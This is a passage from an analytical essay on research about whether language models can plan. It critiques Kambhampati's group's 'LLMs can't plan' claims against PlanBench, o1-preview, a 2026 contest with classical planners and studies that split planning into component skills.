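Any plan that passes is valid under the verifier's rules. The system isn't guaranteed to find one, since that depends on the model's suggestions. The model can also help experts write down the rules and translate plans into a form the verifier can read.

In the 2023 study, Valmeekam's team had tried an early version on 50 problems of each type that GPT-4 had failed, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%), 35 of the Logistics problems (70%) and five of the Mystery Blocksworld problems (10%). The successful Blocksworld attempts took fewer than four rounds on average.

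The position paper reports that performance in Blocksworld improved to 82%, which understates the gain because that figure covers only 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed. If those 50 were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with feedback would solve about 88% of the ordinary puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from GPT-4 using the feedback and how much from having more chances to guess.

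In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs rough plans. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 when it started from nothing, and 20.1 when it started from a random plan. GPT-4's failed plans therefore contained useful information. On Mystery Blocksworld, its plans gave LPG no advantage over starting from nothing.

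Kambhampati and colleagues also tried LLM-Modulo on a travel-planning test, where the best existing methods had succeeded 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report preliminary results about six times better, which would mean the system still failed on roughly 96% of the requests.

### Three meanings of "can't plan"

The group's papers use "can't plan" for three different claims:

- **Poor results:** the models they tested planned badly.
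- **Inability:** a model that writes one token at a time can't plan by itself.
- **Forecast:** later models of this kind won't be able to plan either.

The experiments strongly support the claim that the models performed poorly on planning tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2022 that simple planning tasks were "far beyond the current capabilities of LLMs". The word "current" limits their statement to models of the time, though they had tested only GPT-3. The title *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* has no such limit. Kambhampati was also describing the evidence so far when he said that "nothing that I have read, verified, or done" gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models plan, and when he joked that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem.

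By 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues were claiming that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", which they shortened to "LLMs Can't Plan" in the paper's title. Test scores can't establish the literal claim, and a model that solves a third of the puzzles is hard to describe as unable to plan. The claim makes more sense if "plan" means to plan reliably, regardless of what the objects in the puzzles are called.

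Kambhampati and colleagues also argued from theory that a language model "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", because some problems take much more computation than others but a model spends about the same time on every token. This is a good argument about a model that has to answer a hard question with a single yes or no, but it is weaker for one that can write more before it answers, because every extra token adds computation. They anticipated this objection in a footnote, where they say that chain-of-thought prompting or training on step-by-step data essentially changes the original prompt or training. That narrows the claim to models that answer without working through the problem.

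The argument also doesn't explain the failures on PlanBench, where the puzzles are small enough for a fixed amount of computation to cover every arrangement. Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements on a table, four can form 73, and five can form 501.

The forecast is the least developed of the three claims, and the group stated it more cautiously than the other two. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote of language models that it is "unlikely that they will have System 2 competencies by themselves", using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. As partial support, they repeated their tests on newer models and called all the results dismal. They also wrote that "the choice of LLM doesn't have much bearing on this".

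The paper's own table contradicts that sentence for ordinary Blocksworld. Without an example, Gemini Pro solved 0.5% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3%. With one example, the best score rose from 1% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude 3 Opus. The Mystery Blocksworld scores were a much better reason for pessimism, since no newer model beat GPT-4's 4.3% with one example. Together, the two sets of scores gave readers in mid-2024 reason to doubt that the next models would plan well, but no strong grounds for ruling it out.

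In September 2024, just after OpenAI's o1 appeared, the group published *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?*, which contains a more careful version of the claim, that "planning cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". This claim is about a method, so it could remain true even if a later language model learned to plan by some means other than retrieval.

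## Planning results since reasoning models appeared

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. Their paper, *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?*, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, while the best standard model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

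The obfuscated problems are a better test of Kambhampati's retrieval theory, which predicts that models will fail when the wording is unfamiliar. No standard model had solved 5% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, but o1-preview solved 52.8%. The researchers thought the Mystery wording might have been in o1-preview's training data, so they replaced every name with a new random string. It still solved 37.3%. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of those with random strings.

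o1-preview could often plan with words it had never seen used that way, which is hard to explain as retrieval. But its lower scores on the disguised problems show it also depended on the names. Part of the drop may come from copying errors, because each name in the random version is a 16-character string that the model has to reproduce exactly.

### Longer plans, impossible goals and cost

The group also tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps.

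A constant error rate can't explain this fall. If every small problem had needed only two steps, an assumption that overstates the error rate, o1-preview would have got about 1.1% of its steps wrong, and the product rule would still predict 64% success on a 40-step plan. Its error rate per step must have risen on the larger problems, as Claude's did on the Tower of Hanoi.

The two sets differed in format as well as size. The sample prompts give the small problems in English and the larger ones in PDDL, a change that had halved GPT-4's score in the group's earlier study. The researchers noticed that o1-preview's thinking stopped getting longer beyond a certain difficulty. They suspected that OpenAI had capped the early version's thinking tokens, and wrote that this might have lowered its scores. The 23.6% is therefore a fair measure of what a user would have got in September 2024, but a poor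 guide to how well the model could plan with more thinking tokens.

To test whether o1-preview could recognize an impossible task, the group made 100 goals unreachable by adding a condition to each. The model identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a full and necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, it identified only 16, and it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

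The instructions in the sample prompt for these problems were to find a plan and put nothing else in the answer. A model that followed them literally could not report that no plan existed. This may account for some of the empty plans, but it is a weaker explanation for the 54 invalid ones.

o1-preview was also expensive. A hundred problems cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, and its plans come with a guarantee of correctness. Anyone whose problem is already in PDDL should clearly use the planner. But its speed has no bearing on whether a language model can plan.

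The researchers qualified their view after these results. They called the improvement on PlanBench a "quantum improvement" but said the gains were "not general or robust." They described o1 as an approximate reasoner, while still considering earlier models approximate retrievers. They kept their advice about verifiers, and Valmeekam and colleagues showed that pairing o1 with one improved its results further.

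### A contest with classical planners

In 2026, planning researchers published a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, so that no model could have seen the answers, using eight domains, or kinds of planning problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's original set.

Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, with solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't run a search program. The team checked every plan with VAL, the validator that Kambhampati's group had recommended. For comparison, they ran several classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

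Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best planner solved 234, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-4.1, a standard model that OpenAI released four months before GPT-5, solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. On obfuscated versions of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

These results are strong evidence against the forecast that later models would also plan poorly. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the choice of model made little difference, but two years later one model solved 0 tasks and another solved 245.

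The team made stronger claims as the scores rose. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, had a modest title and presented the work as an update on that year's models, concluding that the models had narrowed the gap with classical planners. With results from newer Gemini models, the team gave the paper a bolder title and claimed to have overturned the finding that language models can't reliably solve even simple planning tasks.

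The new results refute the prediction that people drew from the earlier studies, and any claim that the failure was permanent. They do not refute the studies' own findings, which were about earlier models and agree with GPT-3.5's score of zero.

### What the 11-task lead is worth

Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best planner overall, but the results differed widely between domains. The table also gives the longest plan found by LAMA, one of the planners tested, whose plans are not necessarily the shortest possible.

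| Domain | Task | Largest size | LAMA's longest plan | Gemini's lead over the best planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 252 steps | +21 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 21 steps | +15 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 78 boxes | 860 steps | −7 |
| Miconic | take elevator passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 steps | −9 |
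| Rovers | collect samples and images on a planet | 29 rovers | 1,194 steps | −15 |
| Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport | stack blocks, paint tiles, deliver packages | 477 blocks, 899 tiles, 49 vehicles | 1,194, 62 and 212 steps | +6 in total |

The model leads the planner by 36 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined but trails it by 25 across the other six domains, which leaves it 11 ahead overall. Without Childsnack, the planner would have won by 10 tasks, and without Spanner, by 4. The overall ranking therefore depends on which domains the competition's organizers chose.

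The lead is also small enough to be due to chance. The differences in the table imply that only one of the two solved at least 73 of the tasks, with the model alone solving at least 42 and the planner alone at least 31. If each had been equally likely to solve such a task alone, a gap this large or larger would occur about one time in four. Each model had only one attempt per task, so another run could easily change the total.

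The gains in Childsnack and Spanner probably reflect the limits of planners as much as the ability of the model. LAMA's longest Childsnack plan had 252 steps, so it can't have solved the largest task, which requires serving 284 children. Its longest Spanner plan had 21 steps, which suggests that it solved only small tasks there too.

A likely reason in Spanner is that many planners estimate their distance from the goal by ignoring the facts that each action deletes, which makes the estimate quick to calculate. In the usual version of Spanner, a spanner breaks after one use and the agent can't walk back for another. If deletions are ignored, the first spanner appears to work for every nut, so the planner may have the agent walk past the others and get stuck. A person would notice that the agent should pick up every spanner on the way, and a language model can apply the same rule.

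That ability is useful, but it differs from searching through many possibilities. Several of the domains have a simple method that works for problems of any size if the plan can be any length, such as first putting every block on the table in Blocksworld or carrying elevator passengers one at a time in Miconic. The model did worse than the planner in Sokoban, which has no such method because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

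The team accepted plans of any length and did not test whether the models could find the shortest one, which can be much harder. A solver that knows the simple method still has to carry it out without a mistake, possibly for more than a thousand steps, so these tasks test execution more than they test the kind of search that planning researchers have usually had in mind.

The obfuscated tasks have a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, despite the new names. That required working out what each meaningless symbol stood for, which earlier models had largely failed to do even in PlanBench's tiny problems. But once the model has recognized Blocksworld, it can use what it has already learned about it. A fairer test of planning from rules alone would use newly invented domains that don't match anything in the training data.

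The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of computation used. The models needed far more than the planners, which had a fixed time limit and might have solved more tasks with more time. As with o1, this matters to anyone choosing a tool, but it doesn't make the models' plans less valid.

These objections weaken the claim that language models now plan better than planners, but they don't support the claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for about two thirds of a difficult set of tasks, and that result doesn't depend on how well the planner did.

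### Tests of the separate skills in planning

A score for whole plans shows little about why a model fails. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits planning into eight kinds of question across 13 domains. Models must, for example, list every action possible in a given situation, list every fact an action would change, and name a fact that can never become true.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on identifying the changes an action causes and 80% on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer, but 66% or less on each of the other six tasks. Kokel and colleagues conclude that even current frontier models and reasoning models have "a long way to go" before they can reliably reason about planning.

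The word "current" is out of date. The paper first appeared in March 2025, and its February 2026 revision kept the sentence, which is based on results from the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. By the time of the revision, o1-preview was 17 months old and GPT-5 had been available for half a year. The scores may still be accurate for the models tested, but they don't describe the most capable models of 2026.

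The paper also claims that the models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying which actions are possible. The scoring makes this ability look weaker than it is, because an answer gets credit only if it lists every possible action and no others. If there are eight possible actions and a model includes each one 95% of the time, it will produce the complete list only 66% of the time, even if it never adds a wrong one.

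The question about the next action is more useful here because it is close to a test of shortest plans. A solver that always picks an action that brings the goal closer will find a shortest plan. Multiplying an 80% chance per step over ten such steps gives about an 11% chance of getting them all right. This suggests o1-preview would have done badly if PlanBench had required the shortest plan, though the questions come from different domains and errors may not be independent.

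Kokel's team had also tested the o1 models on *ACPBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark whose questions supply the possible answers. These models beat the best standard models on multiple-choice questions but not on yes-or-no questions, although the team warns that the comparison was not even-handed.

### Two planning abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such uneven scores reflect one planning ability or several. They gave the *ACPBench Hard* questions to open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They then analyzed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

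The version that fitted best has two abilities, and a model needs both to answer correctly:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two parts are 0.95 and 0.30, the chance of a correct answer is about 29%, and raising the first to 1 would increase it only to 30%.

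Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning from structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers what an action does and whether a given plan works. Structural enumeration covers everything that could happen, such as which facts are unreachable or which must become true in every valid plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning, but structural enumeration stayed roughly flat.

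The evidence for two abilities is reasonable but not overwhelming. The researchers also used their formulas to predict whether a model would get a question right when they had held back the answer. The predictions were correct 84.7% of the time when the formulas assumed one ability and 86.1% of the time when they assumed two.

In follow-up experiments, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 56.9% of the questions about unreachable facts, and 70% when given a complete list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce that list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its programs described or explored the problem incorrectly. So the model could often use such a list but had trouble producing one.

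Other results fit the theory less well. The complete list did not help with facts that must become true in every plan, where the score fell from 53.8% to 52.3%. A general method that lets the model keep notes on its earlier attempts raised that score to 65.4%, a bigger gain than it produced on any of the operational questions. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that such general aids don't bring out structural enumeration, citing mainly the scores on unreachable actions, which stayed below 10%.

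They also suggest that closing the gap will probably require more than larger models or longer reasoning, but they can't show this with models of up to 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that they did not test systems such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and that larger models might behave differently. They find it reassuring that the same pattern appeared in three model families, but three families of fairly small models can all share a weakness that larger ones lack.

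The study may still help explain the competition results. A solver can stack blocks by a fixed method without listing the situations it could reach. A model that is strong in operational reasoning but weak in structural enumeration could therefore do well in Blocksworld and badly in Sokoban. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same eight kinds of question would show whether it has this profile.

### Are reasoning models a different kind of system?

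Skeptics can reply that these results don't contradict their original claim. Kambhampati's group argued that language models can't plan, and *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?* puts o1 in a separate category, the "large reasoning model", because it is "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". The group thought o1 was probably a language model inside a larger system that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to produce and select chains of reasoning.

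They drew this distinction in the first week, when o1's was the only success to explain, so they did not invent it to escape later results. They took it from OpenAI, which had announced that it was "resetting the counter back to 1" with the new series. The title of their paper also makes separate claims about the two kinds of model.

GPT-4.1, a standard model from April 2025, solved 20 of the 360 competition tasks, or under 6%, and none after obfuscation. These results fit the group's earlier finding that standard models plan badly and depend heavily on familiar words. The group had also given GPT-4 a dictionary that translated every term in Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary language. If unfamiliar words had been the only obstacle, GPT-4 should have got close to its usual 35%, but it solved only 10%.

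GPT-4.1 might have solved more tasks if the prompt had invited it to reason first. The prompt told every model to provide only the plan. A reasoning model can obey this and still think at length beforehand, but a standard model has to produce the first step without any written work. GPT-4.1 also differs from GPT-5 in more than its reasoning, so the gap between their scores of 20 and 205 doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training alone. Running one model with its thinking switched on and off, as Apple's researchers did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences.

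More recent evidence on standard models is mixed. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld problems, replacing none, some or all of the names with meaningless tokens and changing nothing else. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the ordinary names and 40% with all of them replaced. In a separate test on Logistics problems, it solved almost none.

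The 40% is far above the results on Mystery Blocksworld, where no standard model had reached 5%. The main reason may be that the problems are easier. Half the problems in the set they came from had a solution of four steps or fewer, and in some the goal was already true at the start. But the result makes it harder to say that standard models can't handle disguised problems at all.

Debnath and colleagues also blur the distinction between reasoning models and other language models. In October 2026 they wrote that language models "remain unreliable" at planning, citing papers from 2022 and 2023. They added that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard benchmark problems, although GPT-4 had solved about a third of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems in 2023. These statements omit that some reasoning models now rival classical planners.

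The reply does less to defend the broader claims. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued from theory that a model that spends about the same computation on every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. DeepSeek's R1 still writes one token at a time, and DeepSeek trained it from the same base model as its standard model, V3. Some newer models can reason before answering one request and answer the next directly, using the same parameters. If these are different kinds of system, they differ in how developers train and use them, not in the basic design that the theoretical argument was about.

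The forecast holds up less well. Someone who read in 2024 that language models were unlikely to gain such abilities by themselves would reasonably have expected the next products from OpenAI and Google to plan badly. Learning afterwards that the successful ones had a new name would not have helped that reader. If researchers reclassify every language model that learns to plan as something else, no result could count against the claim that language models can't plan.

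The distinction between reasoning models and other language models can be useful if researchers define reasoning models by how they were trained, without mentioning planning. Researchers can then test the claim that other language models plan badly, which is much narrower than the claim that made the original papers famous. The evidence from GPT-4, LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mostly supports this narrower claim.

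Kambhampati's position seems to have moved in this direction. He told *Quanta Magazine* in 2026 that newer models had pushed their "inference horizon" further, which describes a limit that can change between models. None of the studies here includes a model released after July 2026, so they can't show where that limit is now.
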